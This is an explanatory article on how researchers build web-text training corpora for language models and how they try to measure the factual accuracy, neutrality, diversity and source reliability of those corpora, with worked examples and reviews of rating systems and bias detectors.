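# Measuring objectivity and diversity in the training corpora of language models

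## What is a training corpus, and what does it take to measure one?

A training corpus is the body of text from which a language model learns. Most of that learning happens in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its parameters to predict each next one. In post-training, developers tune the model on example dialogues and on people's preferences between answers. Nearly all the text a model trains on comes from the pretraining corpus, so people with different concerns want largely the same things from it: true statements, reliable sources, neutral wording and varied viewpoints.

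Researchers can measure a corpus's file size directly, but accuracy, neutrality and diversity are constructs, abstract properties that they can measure only through indicators. They have to choose a rule, which social scientists call an operationalization, for turning each property into a count or a score. Two teams can choose different rules for the same property and get different answers about the same corpus. They can also disagree about what "the corpus" is, because it results from a long series of engineering choices.

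### From a web page to a corpus

Most open corpora take their web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has been running since 2007. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl took two weeks and collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, makes the next steps easiest to follow because it gives a count after almost every one. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Each document arrives as HTML, full of menus and cookie notices, and an extraction program has to pull out the readable text. The choice of program affects how well the trained model performs. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise identical models on the output of three extractors and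 scored them on 22 benchmark tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text files scored 20.7, and the models trained on the output of two stricter programs scored 24.1 and 24.5.

The Olmo 3 pipeline next applies rules that drop pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or repetition. A language classifier then keeps only English pages, which leaves 38.8 billion documents. Such rules are crude and remove more than junk. C4, an older corpus, keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark, and Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that this rule alone removes around 30% of the tokens. C4 also drops every page that contains a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*,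 found that the list disproportionately removes text in African American English and text that discusses LGBTQ+ identities.

The next step is to remove duplicates. Removing exact copies cuts the Olmo 3 pool by two thirds, to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies cuts it to 9.8 billion. The usual technique for finding near-copies, MinHash, breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few words and computes numerical fingerprints from them. If two documents share a fraction *s* of all their distinct runs, any one fingerprint matches with probability *s*. Penedo and colleagues used 112 fingerprints in 14 groups of eight, and counted two documents as duplicates if all eight fingerprints matched in at least one group. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or 77% for documents that share three quarters of their runs and 5% for documents that share half.

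Deduplication can greatly affect measurements of how common a view is. A news agency report that 300 sites reprint counts as 300 documents before this step and perhaps one after it. More deduplication is not always better. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their crawls at once, they had 4 trillion tokens left, and the little that survived from the oldest crawl contained more advertising and keyword lists than the text they had removed. They instead removed duplicates within each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, so an unchanged page can appear in their corpus up to 96 times.

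After a last step that removes repeated passages, the Olmo 3 pool holds 9.7 billion web documents, about 4% of the starting number. A quality classifier, a small model that scores each document so that developers can favour those with high scores, sorts them into 20 tiers within each of 24 topics. The developers then mix the web text with other sources. Web pages make up 76.1% of the final 5.93 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, and Wikipedia, with its sister project Wikibooks, 0.04%.

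To set the proportions, the developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a regression to predict benchmark performance from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted result. It contains far more science and software text than the raw crawl. They also repeated the best pages. In one example from *Olmo 3*, they dropped the bottom 40% of documents and included the top 5% seven times. Mathematical web pages account for 34 billion tokens in the pool and 152 billion in the mix. A researcher who wants to measure what the model trained on therefore has to measure the mix rather than the pool.

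None of these steps checks whether a page is true or fair. A filter's "quality" here means how well models trained on the text it keeps do on benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models to make such comparisons, and Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments. This work is careful, but it doesn't measure whether a corpus is accurate or balanced.

### The corpora that anyone can inspect

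Six open corpora come up again and again in the research. The token counts below are those that Li and colleagues give.

| Corpus | Year | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2020 | 160 billion | One Common Crawl snapshot, from April 2019, after simple rules |
| The Pile | 2020 | 300 billion | Text from one crawl plus other collections, books among them |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 600 billion | Common Crawl only, after stricter rules and deduplication |
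| Dolma | 2024 | 3 trillion | Common Crawl plus sources such as Wikipedia and academic papers |
| FineWeb | 2024 | 15 trillion | 96 Common Crawl snapshots |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | 3.8 trillion | The top tenth, by quality score, of a cleaned-up pool that began at 240 trillion tokens |

Researchers study these corpora because they can download them. Li and colleagues point out that the training sets of the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models are not public, even though anyone can download the models. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) also complain that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their data. Developers often treat their curation methods as trade secrets, and some, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers.

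How far findings on open corpora apply to undisclosed ones is therefore a matter of judgement. One result is somewhat encouraging. A model with 7 billion parameters that Li and colleagues trained mostly on DCLM-Baseline scored 64% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 66% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose corpus is undisclosed. But models can get equal exam scores even if their training corpora differ widely in, say, how much partisan news they contain.

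The open corpora are also closely related. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) traces the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Its web pages come from DCLM-Baseline, its papers, mathematics and encyclopedia text from Dolma, and its code from a third collection, StarCoder. DCLM-Baseline uses RefinedWeb's rules, and FineWeb borrows from both RefinedWeb and C4. If a study finds the same tilt in four of these corpora, the results should therefore count as fewer than four independent findings.

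### Samples and units

Counting words or web addresses across a whole corpus takes fairly little computing. Elazar and colleagues did it for ten corpora, totaling more than 35 terabytes, on a single machine with 224 processors. Judging what the text means takes much more. To find educational pages in FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model rate 460,000 pages, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Even the small classifier took 6,000 hours of high-end graphics processor time to run over the full corpus. Any measurement that needs a large model or a human reader has to use a sample.

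A sample is enough to measure common properties of a corpus. Dodge and colleagues looked up the server locations of 175,000 randomly chosen pages from C4 and found 51.3% of them in the United States. The 95% margin of sampling error on that figure is only about 0.2 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.513 × 0.487 / 175,000)). The bigger problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that a page's server may not be in its author's country. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, despite its many millions of English speakers, and we cannot tell from the data whether Indians write less for the web or rent American servers.

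Rare properties are harder to measure with a random sample. C4 contains 365 million pages, of which 58,394 come from US military sites. A random sample of 175,000 pages would include about 28 of them, give or take ten, which is too few to learn much about their content. A viewpoint that few people write about would be hard to study for the same reason.

Measurements of a corpus also depend on the unit counted. Elazar and colleagues found that the largest single source in C4 is the New York Times by documents but Google's patent site by tokens, because patents are long. Units are easy to confuse. The introduction to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* gives C4 as 365 million domains, while a table in the same paper gives 365 million documents. Token counts also vary with the program that splits the text. Dodge and colleagues counted 156 billion tokens in C4, and Elazar and colleagues, using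 a different program, counted 153.6 billion. Penedo and colleagues put the total at 172 billion.

Measuring a corpus in documents can give a very different result from measuring it in text. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) studied 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl, when Common Crawl stored only the first mebibyte of any file. It compared the stored versions with complete copies that other researchers had downloaded later. The limit had truncated 23% of the documents, and those documents held 63% of the text.

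The reason is that a few long files hold much of the text. Half the tokens are in 3% of the documents that contain any text, while about 6% are in the 46% of files with three pages or fewer. Two common PDF readers recovered only 11.4% and 1.4% of the text in the truncated files, so between 55% and 62% of all the text was out of reach. Common Crawl raised its limit to five mebibytes in March 2025, but Foppiano estimates that the new limit would still truncate 6% of these documents and 30% of their text.

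PDFs are an extreme case, and ordinary web pages vary much less in length. The recommendation to report both tokens and documents still seems right for corpora in general, with domains as a third unit, because a figure like "5% of the corpus is news" means little without a unit. Models train on tokens, so these are the natural unit for questions about influence on the model. Document counts come closer to the number of separate pieces of writing, and domain counts to the number of publishers. Domains matter most when a researcher rates whole sites for reliability.

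### What makes a number a measurement

Psychologists and sociologists have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as self-esteem, and measurement theory is their set of rules for doing so. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that dataset builders should adopt those rules before they call a dataset diverse. The builders would first define the construct (the concept they want to measure) and then operationalize it (decide how to measure it). They would then test whether the measure gives the same result when applied again, and whether it captures the concept it is named after. The usual terms for these two properties are reliability and validity. Repeatability is a safer word than reliability here, because a news site can also be reliable in a different sense.

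A curator who wants "diverse" text can go wrong early by not defining the word. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, borrow a distinction from ecology between richness, the number of kinds present, and evenness, how equally they are represented. If a corpus has 50 articles on each side of a dispute and the curator adds 900 more from one side, its richness stays the same, since there are still two sides, but its evenness falls as the split goes from 50–50 to 95–5. The larger corpus is as diverse as the original only if the curator meant richness.

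Repeatability is easier to test. Where people label documents, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the labellers' rate of agreement for chance: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The correction can be large. If two labellers each call 90% of documents neutral and agree on 90% of them, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. But low agreement doesn't always mean the measure is faulty. Zhao and colleagues note that a majority vote can erase the perspective of a whole group. On a question like "is this article slanted?", the disagreement may be the most informative part of the data.

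Software needs the same check. Foppiano's two PDF readers agreed to within 1.7% on intact files but differed by a factor of eight on truncated ones, so the amount of recoverable text is defined only for a particular program.

Validity comes in several kinds, and a measure can have one and lack another. A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct. Nguyen and Ploeger's example of a measure without it is a dialect score that recognises only a few of the major dialects. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Foppiano tested this by repeating the analysis with page counts from a separate program, and found nearly the same concentration. Files of more than 50 pages hold 54.3% of the pages and 53.5% of the tokens.

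Discriminant validity is the reverse, and means that measures of unrelated things should not move together. A factual accuracy score that rose with correct spelling would be suspect, because people can spell falsehoods correctly. To test concurrent validity, a researcher checks whether the measure separates groups already known to differ. A topic variety score, for example, should rank The Pile above a collection of only patents.

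The kind of validity that matters most for language models is predictive validity, which is whether a measured property of a corpus forecasts how a model trained on it will behave. One strong result exists for benchmark scores. Li and colleagues built corpora by ten different methods and trained models of several sizes on each. The scores of models with about 400 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlated with those of 7-billion-parameter models at 0.84, 0.96 and 0.98. Small models' scores can therefore predict those of larger models, but this doesn't require measuring the text itself. Forecasting a model's political leanings or truthfulness from the contents of its corpus is much harder.

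### How builders of "diverse" datasets have done

Zhao and colleagues also checked how often dataset builders follow these steps. They searched the main conferences in computer vision, language processing, machine learning and AI fairness for papers up to September 2022 that introduced a dataset and mentioned diversity or bias. They screened the results by hand, then drew 135 image and text datasets at random. Three of the researchers coded each paper for features such as a concrete definition, a reason for wanting diversity and details of quality control.

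Only 52.9% gave an explicit reason why the data needed to be diverse. This figure seems to exclude datasets concerned purely with bias, which the coders marked as not applicable. The builders also meant very different things by "diverse". The most common meaning, used for 58 datasets, was variety in what each item contains, such as vocabulary or objects in a scene. Others meant variety of sources, subject areas or people depicted, and two meant variety among the annotators. The list has no separate category for variety of opinion.

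Many dataset builders treated size as if it were diversity. One team that collected photographs of crowds argued that "such a large number of images" would bring more variety of backgrounds and scenes. More data sometimes does add variety, but it can also come mostly from one side, as the 95–5 example shows. For the same reason, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens does not necessarily contain every viewpoint in fair proportion.

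Checking was weaker still, since only 56.3% of the datasets had details of quality control and about three quarters of the papers did not discuss the limitations of their collection method. The review's own coding is also hard to verify. Its coders had only three datasets in common and split the other 132 between them, so there is no way to know how often they would have agreed. The datasets are also older and mostly far smaller than a pretraining corpus, so the percentages cannot be assumed to hold for FineWeb or Dolma.

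For 48.5% of the datasets, the builders offered a model's performance as evidence that the data were good. Zhao and colleagues object that a model can score well by learning shortcuts, in which case its score is little evidence of the data's diversity. The builders of FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline also chose their filters by benchmark score, but performance on a multiple-choice exam has no obvious connection to how many sides of a dispute a corpus contains.

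## What could it mean for a corpus to be objective?

People who ask for an "objective" training corpus may mean any of five properties: true statements, reliable sources, neutral wording, balance between the sides of a dispute, or a fair procedure for choosing the text. A corpus can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004), the philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes eight senses of the word and argues that none reduces to another. All eight are used to call for trust, which Douglas paraphrases as "I endorse this and you should too". A curator who calls a corpus objective without naming a property tells readers little more than that they should trust it.

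### Five properties

Factual accuracy is a property of single statements, and a researcher can score a document or a corpus by the share of its checkable statements that are true. Source reliability is a property of a publisher or web domain, so every page on a site gets the same score regardless of its quality. Neutral wording is mainly a property of sentences, and a simple score is the share of sentences without loaded terms or opinions stated as fact.

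Balance is a property of a document or a whole corpus, since one sentence rarely has room for two sides. A simple score for a two-sided dispute is twice the smaller side's share of the argument, which is 0% for a one-sided text and 100% for an even split.

Procedural fairness is a property of the rule that selected the text. One way to measure it is to calculate the fraction of each side's pages that the rule keeps, then divide the lower fraction by the higher. This requires the rejected pages, so the finished corpus alone is not enough.

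A procedure can be uniform and still unfair. Douglas calls a process procedurally objective if it gives the same result whoever carries it out, like marking a multiple-choice test. C4's rule of removing any page that contains a word from a list of "bad" words meets that standard, yet it disproportionately removes text in African American English. Douglas argues that a rigid rule takes away individual judgement, but that people's values still shape the choice of inputs and thresholds.

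### Scoring a small corpus

Suppose a curator has four documents about a town's plan to lower its speed limit. The documents are the same length and contain the same number of checkable statements. All the figures are invented.

| Document | Share of argument for the plan | Factual accuracy | Source reliability | Neutral wording | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furious blog post for the plan | 100% | 100% | 50% | 30% | 0% |
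| Newspaper story | 70% | 90% | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| Motoring club's factsheet against the plan | 0% | 60% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Transcript of a school debate | 50% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 100% |
| Whole corpus | 55% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 90% |

Each document has the best score on one property. The blog post is the most accurate but has the worst, or joint worst, score on everything else. The corpus scores 90% for balance, although its documents average only 40%, because the blog post and the factsheet are slanted in opposite directions. Other faults don't cancel out. A false statement for the plan doesn't correct a false statement against it, and combining two angry texts doesn't make the corpus calm.

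Filtering for one property can reduce another. If the curator keeps only the two most accurate documents, the blog post and the newspaper story, accuracy rises from 80% to 95% but balance falls from 90% to 30%. If the curator instead keeps the two most neutrally worded documents, accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

To score the procedure, suppose that the curator picked the four documents from 60 pages, of which 40 leaned towards the plan, 10 leaned against it and 10 were even. The curator kept two of the 40 (5%) and one of the 10 against (10%), so the procedure scores 50%. The corpus is nearly balanced only because the curator treated the two sides unequally. When one side writes much more than the other, a curator has to choose between equal treatment of pages and equal space for views. (If one side's pages are also better written or better sourced, equal rates may not be the right test of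 fairness either.)

### True but one-sided, false but neutrally reported

An advocate can shift the balance of a corpus without writing a false or loaded sentence, by choosing which true facts to add. *Small edits, large models* (2026) studies the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group that improves Wikipedia's coverage of animal welfare. The paper describes their edits as factual, compliant with Wikipedia's policies and able to survive ordinary editorial review, and documents their influence on language models. A researcher who checked such edits one at a time for accuracy and tone would find nothing wrong. To see any tilt, the researcher would have to count what the corpus includes and omits on the subject.

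Conversely, a neutral report can contain a false claim. "The senator said that the bridge had collapsed" is true if the senator said it, even if the bridge is still standing. A fact checker has to decide whether to score the report or the claim inside it, and the two choices can give very different accuracy figures for a corpus full of news. Neutrality of wording should be judged on the report, because the writer has attributed the claim without endorsing it.

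### False balance

Equal space is a poor target when the evidence strongly favours one side. An article that split its space equally between the finding that vaccines do not cause autism and the claim that they do would score perfectly on a measure of balance, but it would mislead readers about the evidence. Critics of journalism call this false balance. Wikipedia tries to avoid it by giving views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, so its idea of neutrality depends on a judgement about which sources are reliable.

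Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, rejects this approach in an essay from the *Nine Theses on Wikipedia* series. He argues that speaking of "false balance" means picking winners and losers among views, regardless of how common those views are in the general population, and that this is the opposite of neutral.

Much of this disagreement is about the target, meaning the share of space each view should get. Suppose 95% of specialists and 60% of the public accept a claim, and an article gives the claim 60% of its space. The article matches public opinion, but it gives the claim 10 percentage points more than an equal split would and 35 points less than specialist opinion would. A balance score therefore means little unless the researcher states the target.

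Douglas's account of value-neutral objectivity, which means taking a balanced position across a range of values, helps show where balance is appropriate. Balance suits legitimate conflicts, such as the one between industrial jobs and the health damage the industry may cause. It is the wrong aim where one end of the range is racist or sexist, because we have good moral reasons not to balance other values against racist or sexist ones.

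I think Sanger's objection is strongest for disputes about values, where specialists have no special authority, and weakest for factual questions, where a belief's popularity is poor evidence that it is true.

Many disputes mix factual questions with value judgments. A debate about lowering a speed limit, for example, involves both how many deaths the change would prevent and whether that justifies longer journeys. A researcher can score the factual part for accuracy and the rest for balance.

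### Wikipedia's policy and the datasets built on it

Most attempts to measure neutral wording start from Wikipedia because its editors have applied a written standard for two decades. An early version of its neutral point of view policy is explicitly not based on the assumption that an article can be written from one unbiased, "objective" point of view. Under that version, editors should represent all sides fairly and not imply that any one of them is correct.

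A later version, which *WETBench* (2025) quotes in its instructions to language models, lists six principles. Editors should avoid stating opinions as facts, seriously contested assertions as facts, or facts as opinions. They should prefer nonjudgmental language, refrain from editorialising, and indicate the relative prominence of opposing views. An editor needs to know the literature to apply the last principle, which concerns balance. The others mostly concern wording, so they are easier to test on single sentences.

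Researchers use the edits to label text as biased or neutral. When an editor rewrites a sentence and gives neutrality as the reason, the old version becomes an example of biased text and the new version an example of neutral text. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) traces the method to Recasens and colleagues (2013), who used such edits to identify the words that made sentences non-neutral. In their study, human annotators identified the biased word only 37% of the time, and the researchers' software did so 34% of the time.

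The most widely used collection is the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which Pryzant and colleagues published in 2020. They crawled 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019, kept those with a neutrality-related justification, and filtered out changes that affected only grammar or other incidental details. They found that 94.4% of the remaining changes concerned bias.

The "neutral" labels are less reliable. Each comes from one editor at one time, and the dataset leaves out the rest of the article. In one pair, the original sentence said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which is a stronger claim, and the dataset labels the result neutral.

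### How well can software detect biased wording?

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and GPT-4 on this corpus. They showed each model 300 edits, half biased and half neutral, under six prompts. Some prompts contained Wikipedia's guidelines, and some contained ten labelled examples. Average accuracy was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best combination of model and prompt reached 63%. Neither the guidelines nor the examples made a statistically significant difference to any model's accuracy.

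The models also made different kinds of error. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 classified 83% of the edits as biased, while Mistral-Medium too often classified them as neutral. All three did best when a sentence contained an obviously subjective word, but such words also led to neutral sentences being classified as biased. For example, one edit reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 classified it as biased on the grounds that it stated an opinion as fact, although the writer had attributed the opinion to the advertisement.

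Errors of this size make it almost impossible to measure how much biased wording a corpus contains. Across all prompts, the models correctly classified 63% of biased edits and 53% of neutral ones. At those rates, a detector would flag 48.6% of sentences in a corpus where 10% were biased (0.1 × 0.63 + 0.9 × 0.47), and doubling the biased share to 20% would raise that only to 50.2%. A researcher could try to correct for the errors, but the 53% figure has a confidence interval from 51% to 55%. In the first corpus, that uncertainty alone would put the corrected estimate anywhere from below zero to 20%.

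The same study casts doubt on whether one editor's decision is the right standard. When GPT-4 rewrote biased sentences, it removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but also many that they had kept, so only 37% of its deletions matched theirs. Yet 147 American crowdworkers, comparing the versions without knowing which was which, judged the model's more neutral than the editors' about 70% of the time. Smoother prose may partly explain this preference, since the model also changed grammar and style. Still, a detector that matched the public's judgments would not necessarily match those of Wikipedia's editors.

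Training a small model for one narrow kind of bias works somewhat better. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Detecting Peacock behavior with LLMs* describes a 2024 test on "peacock" language, Wikipedia's name for promotional wording. The foundation wanted precision (the share of flagged texts that were promotional) above 70% and recall (the share of promotional texts that were flagged) above 50%. The best result from a prompted large model was 54% precision and 24% recall. BERT, a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, reached 72% and 40%. But the trained BERT model caught only 10% of the texts that editors had marked as advertisements and 6% of those they had marked for vague, unattributed claims. A low count of promotional language is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of slant.

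The Wikimedia Foundation has since put a tone model into use, and its *AI/ML Request* lists 17 supported languages. The request notes that the model has to follow each wiki's own rules about what counts as biased. Volunteers the foundation consulted also reported that some languages don't distinguish strongly between promotional, vague and non-neutral wording. The same score could therefore mean different things in different languages.

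Some evidence suggests that the flags match what editors object to. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*, editors reversed 24.7% of the edits that received several warnings, compared with 13.8% of those that received one. But editors reverse changes for many reasons, and longer additions probably have more chances to trigger a warning.

Newer large models still differ in how much bias they find. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four of them rate articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. The scale ran from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 25% of the articles neutral, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 87% neutral. All four models gave the same rating to only 24% of articles. Krippendorff's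 alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40.

The four models agreed much more about which encyclopedia was further from neutral. All four, including Grok, gave Grokipedia the higher average bias, though the gap ranged from 0.04 for Grok to 0.24 for Claude, on a scale where the maximum is 2. In the pooled ratings, Grokipedia was relatively favourable to economically right-wing politicians, and Wikipedia to politicians who support LGBT equality.

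The prompt's definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's own policy, which might have biased the ratings in Wikipedia's favour. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. That makes the prompt an unlikely source of bias, but the models may have learned what neutral writing looks like from Wikipedia itself. Douglas warns that agreement between methods is only as convincing as the methods are independent. Nobody has compared these ratings with human ones.

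### Can any corpus be neutral?

Zhao and colleagues argue that no dataset is neutral, because every dataset reflects the values of the people who made it. Curators decide which sources to include, which categories to use and which differences matter. Even a definition can make a contested belief seem legitimate, as when a dataset records gender as binary. An unfiltered web crawl has the same problem, because it gives the most weight to whoever publishes the most pages.

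This argument refutes the claim that a corpus could be free of values, but it does not show that all corpora are equally slanted or that measuring them is pointless. Zhao and colleagues themselves recommend measurement as the remedy, and Douglas treats every sense of objectivity as a matter of degree. A researcher can show that one corpus contains fewer false statements than another, or covers the sides of a particular dispute more evenly, without claiming that either corpus is neutral.

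Comparison still involves value judgements, especially when someone wants a single objectivity score. In the speed-limit corpus, weighting the four document scores equally puts the newspaper story first with 84%, ahead of the school debate with 75%. If balance counts for half and the other three properties share the rest equally, the debate comes first, by 83% to 76%. Both rankings use the same measurements, and no further measurement could settle which weighting is right.

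## How can the reliability of web sources be rated at scale?

Source reliability is the easiest of the five properties to measure across a whole corpus, because a researcher can quickly look up a publisher's rating and apply it to every page on the site. Checking the statements on billions of pages would be very expensive. The main difficulty is that people have rated only thousands of sites, while a crawl contains millions.

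### How people rate news sites

NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sources, has journalists check each site against nine criteria. According to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, a site gets all the points for a criterion or none. Avoiding false or egregiously misleading content is worth 22 points, gathering and presenting information responsibly 18, correcting errors 12.5, separating news from opinion 12.5, and avoiding deceptive headlines 10. Disclosures about ownership, advertising, editors and authors make up the other 25. NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60.

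The score measures good journalistic practice as well as accuracy, so a low score alone doesn't show that a site publishes falsehoods. For example, an accurate one-person blog with no advertising would lose 42.5 points if it had never published a correction, mixed news with undisclosed opinion, and didn't name its owner, editor or author. Its score of 57.5 would count as unreliable. In principle, a site that fails the two heaviest criteria, on false content and responsible reporting, but passes the other seven would score 60 and count as "credible with exceptions". Few sites probably fit either description exactly.

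Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organization that many misinformation researchers rely on, rates a source's factual reliability and political leaning separately. Its *Methodology* bases 40% of the factual score on failed fact checks, 25% on sourcing, 25% on transparency and 10% on one-sidedness. Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full news stories from each source.

The organization also publishes an overall credibility rating, which adds up points for factual reporting, political leaning, traffic and age. A new site with little traffic and a "high" factual rating gets 3 points for factual reporting. If it is also rated "least biased", it gets 3 more, and the total of 6 means high credibility. If it is clearly left- or right-wing, it gets only 1 more, and the total of 4 means medium credibility. A researcher who used this rating to show that partisan sites are less credible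 would get that result partly because the formula gives those sites fewer points.

The Iffy index is a list of unreliable sites drawn from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Its creator, Barrett Golding, told RJI, a journalism institute, that it includes only sites with low or very low factual ratings and ignores bias. Bias still has a small effect, because one-sidedness counts for a tenth of the factual rating.

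### How far the raters agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings that together cover 11,520 domains. The sets included NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, the Iffy index and a small set from professional fact-checkers. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so the raters broadly agree on which sites are better.

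The sets of ratings agree less about individual sites. On a scale from 0 to 1, the left-leaning site Common Dreams got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. The right-leaning site Breitbart got 0.50 from NewsGuard and 0 from another set of ratings.

A cut-off chosen for one set of ratings doesn't transfer to another. A threshold of 0.60 would class 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated as low quality, compared with 29% of those rated by the company Ad Fontes Media. Part of that gap comes from the choice of sites, because the fact-checkers rated only 60, most of them poor. A claim that "10% of this corpus comes from unreliable sites" therefore needs to specify both the rating set and the threshold.

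Lin and colleagues also combined the ratings into one score per domain. The published score leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because NewsGuard doesn't allow others to publish aggregates that include them, but including them changes the results little. The statistical method finds the single scale that explains the most variation among the ratings, in this case 68%. Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Infowars 0.05.

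But most domains appear in only one or two sets, so software had to estimate the missing ratings. Without the Iffy index, which is only a list, the five remaining sets, including NewsGuard's, covered 16,504 of the 57,600 possible combinations of rating set and domain, and the software filled in the other 71%. When Lin and colleagues tested the software by hiding known ratings, it recovered them fairly well. The agreement among the six sets is also somewhat less impressive than agreement among six independent opinions would be, because the Iffy index copies Media Bias/Fact Check, which itself relies on professional fact-checkers.

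### Thousands of ratings, millions of domains

Media Bias/Fact Check had reviewed 10,808 sources by July 2026, according to its *About This Data*. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* reports more than 35,000, but that count includes television channels, podcasts and social media accounts. Even if Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl included all 11,520 domains in the combined set, they would be about one in 2,900 of its 33.1 million domains.

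This makes the gap look worse than it is, because popular sites publish far more than obscure ones. NewsGuard says that the publishers it rates account for over 95% of online engagement with news. The larger problem is that much of a web corpus isn't news. Dodge and colleagues found several newspapers among the 25 largest sites in C4, but also scientific publishers, a stock-tip site, the document-sharing platform Scribd and a distributed file system. Criteria such as whether a site separates news from opinion make little sense for a file system. NewsGuard gives no score to platforms whose users publish with little vetting, and Lin and colleagues excluded WordPress, Blogspot and Medium from their analysis for a similar reason. A curator who wants to rate the rest of the web has to predict the ratings.

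### Predicting ratings from links and text

*CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to rate the reliability of web sources. It is based on the idea that a site's links carry information about its quality, since unreliable sites often link to one another. The software uses each monthly Common Crawl release to map which domains link to which, and drops domains with fewer than three links. The researchers studied three months from late 2024 in detail, and the map for each month has 45 to 51 million domains and at least a billion links.

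The software then describes each domain in two ways. A language model converts the text of its pages into a list of numbers, so that sites with similar text get similar lists. A second model, a graph neural network, gives every domain random numbers and then repeatedly mixes in the numbers of the domains linked to it. After three rounds, each domain's numbers reflect sites up to three links away. A small network predicts the domain's score from both descriptions. To capture change over time, Kondrup and colleagues averaged the descriptions over three months.

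They trained this system on 60% of the domains that Lin and colleagues had scored, used 20% to tune it, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The table shows how far, on average, the predictions for December 2024 were from the expert scores on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Guessing the average score for every site | 0.167 |
| Language model given only the site's name | 0.162 |
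| The same model with web search | 0.158 |
| Best earlier method, using link statistics | 0.145 |
| Links only | 0.128 |
| Text only | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 |

The full system has about 36% less error than guessing the average. (The paper's abstract compares 0.107 with 0.162, but 0.145 is the fairer comparison.) An error of 0.107 is roughly the gap between the Guardian, at 0.75, and the New York Times. The largest single error was 0.515, about the gap between Breitbart and the Washington Post. The system could be useful for estimating the average quality of a large group of sites, but it is too inaccurate for a curator deciding whether to drop a particular newspaper. Its accuracy is also unknown on the tens of millions of domains that no expert has rated, most of which are not news sites.

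Kondrup and colleagues also trained a version that classifies sites as credible or not credible. They assembled 662,575 labelled domains, by far the largest collection of its kind, and reached 85% accuracy, compared with 53% for always giving the same answer. But this result is mostly evidence that the system can recognise phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, because nearly all the labels come from lists of phishing sites and of the legitimate sites used for comparison. Only 4,818 domains, or 0.7%, come from lists about misinformation. Training on those alone and testing on the whole range of sites gave 47% accuracy, which is worse than always giving the same answer.

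Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) built *CRED-1*, an open dataset of 2,672 domains with known credibility problems, by merging the Iffy index with an older list called OpenSources. They found that phishing and misinformation have little in common. Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns users about phishing and malware, flagged only two of the domains. The median age of the domains was 14 years, whereas phishing domains tend to be new.

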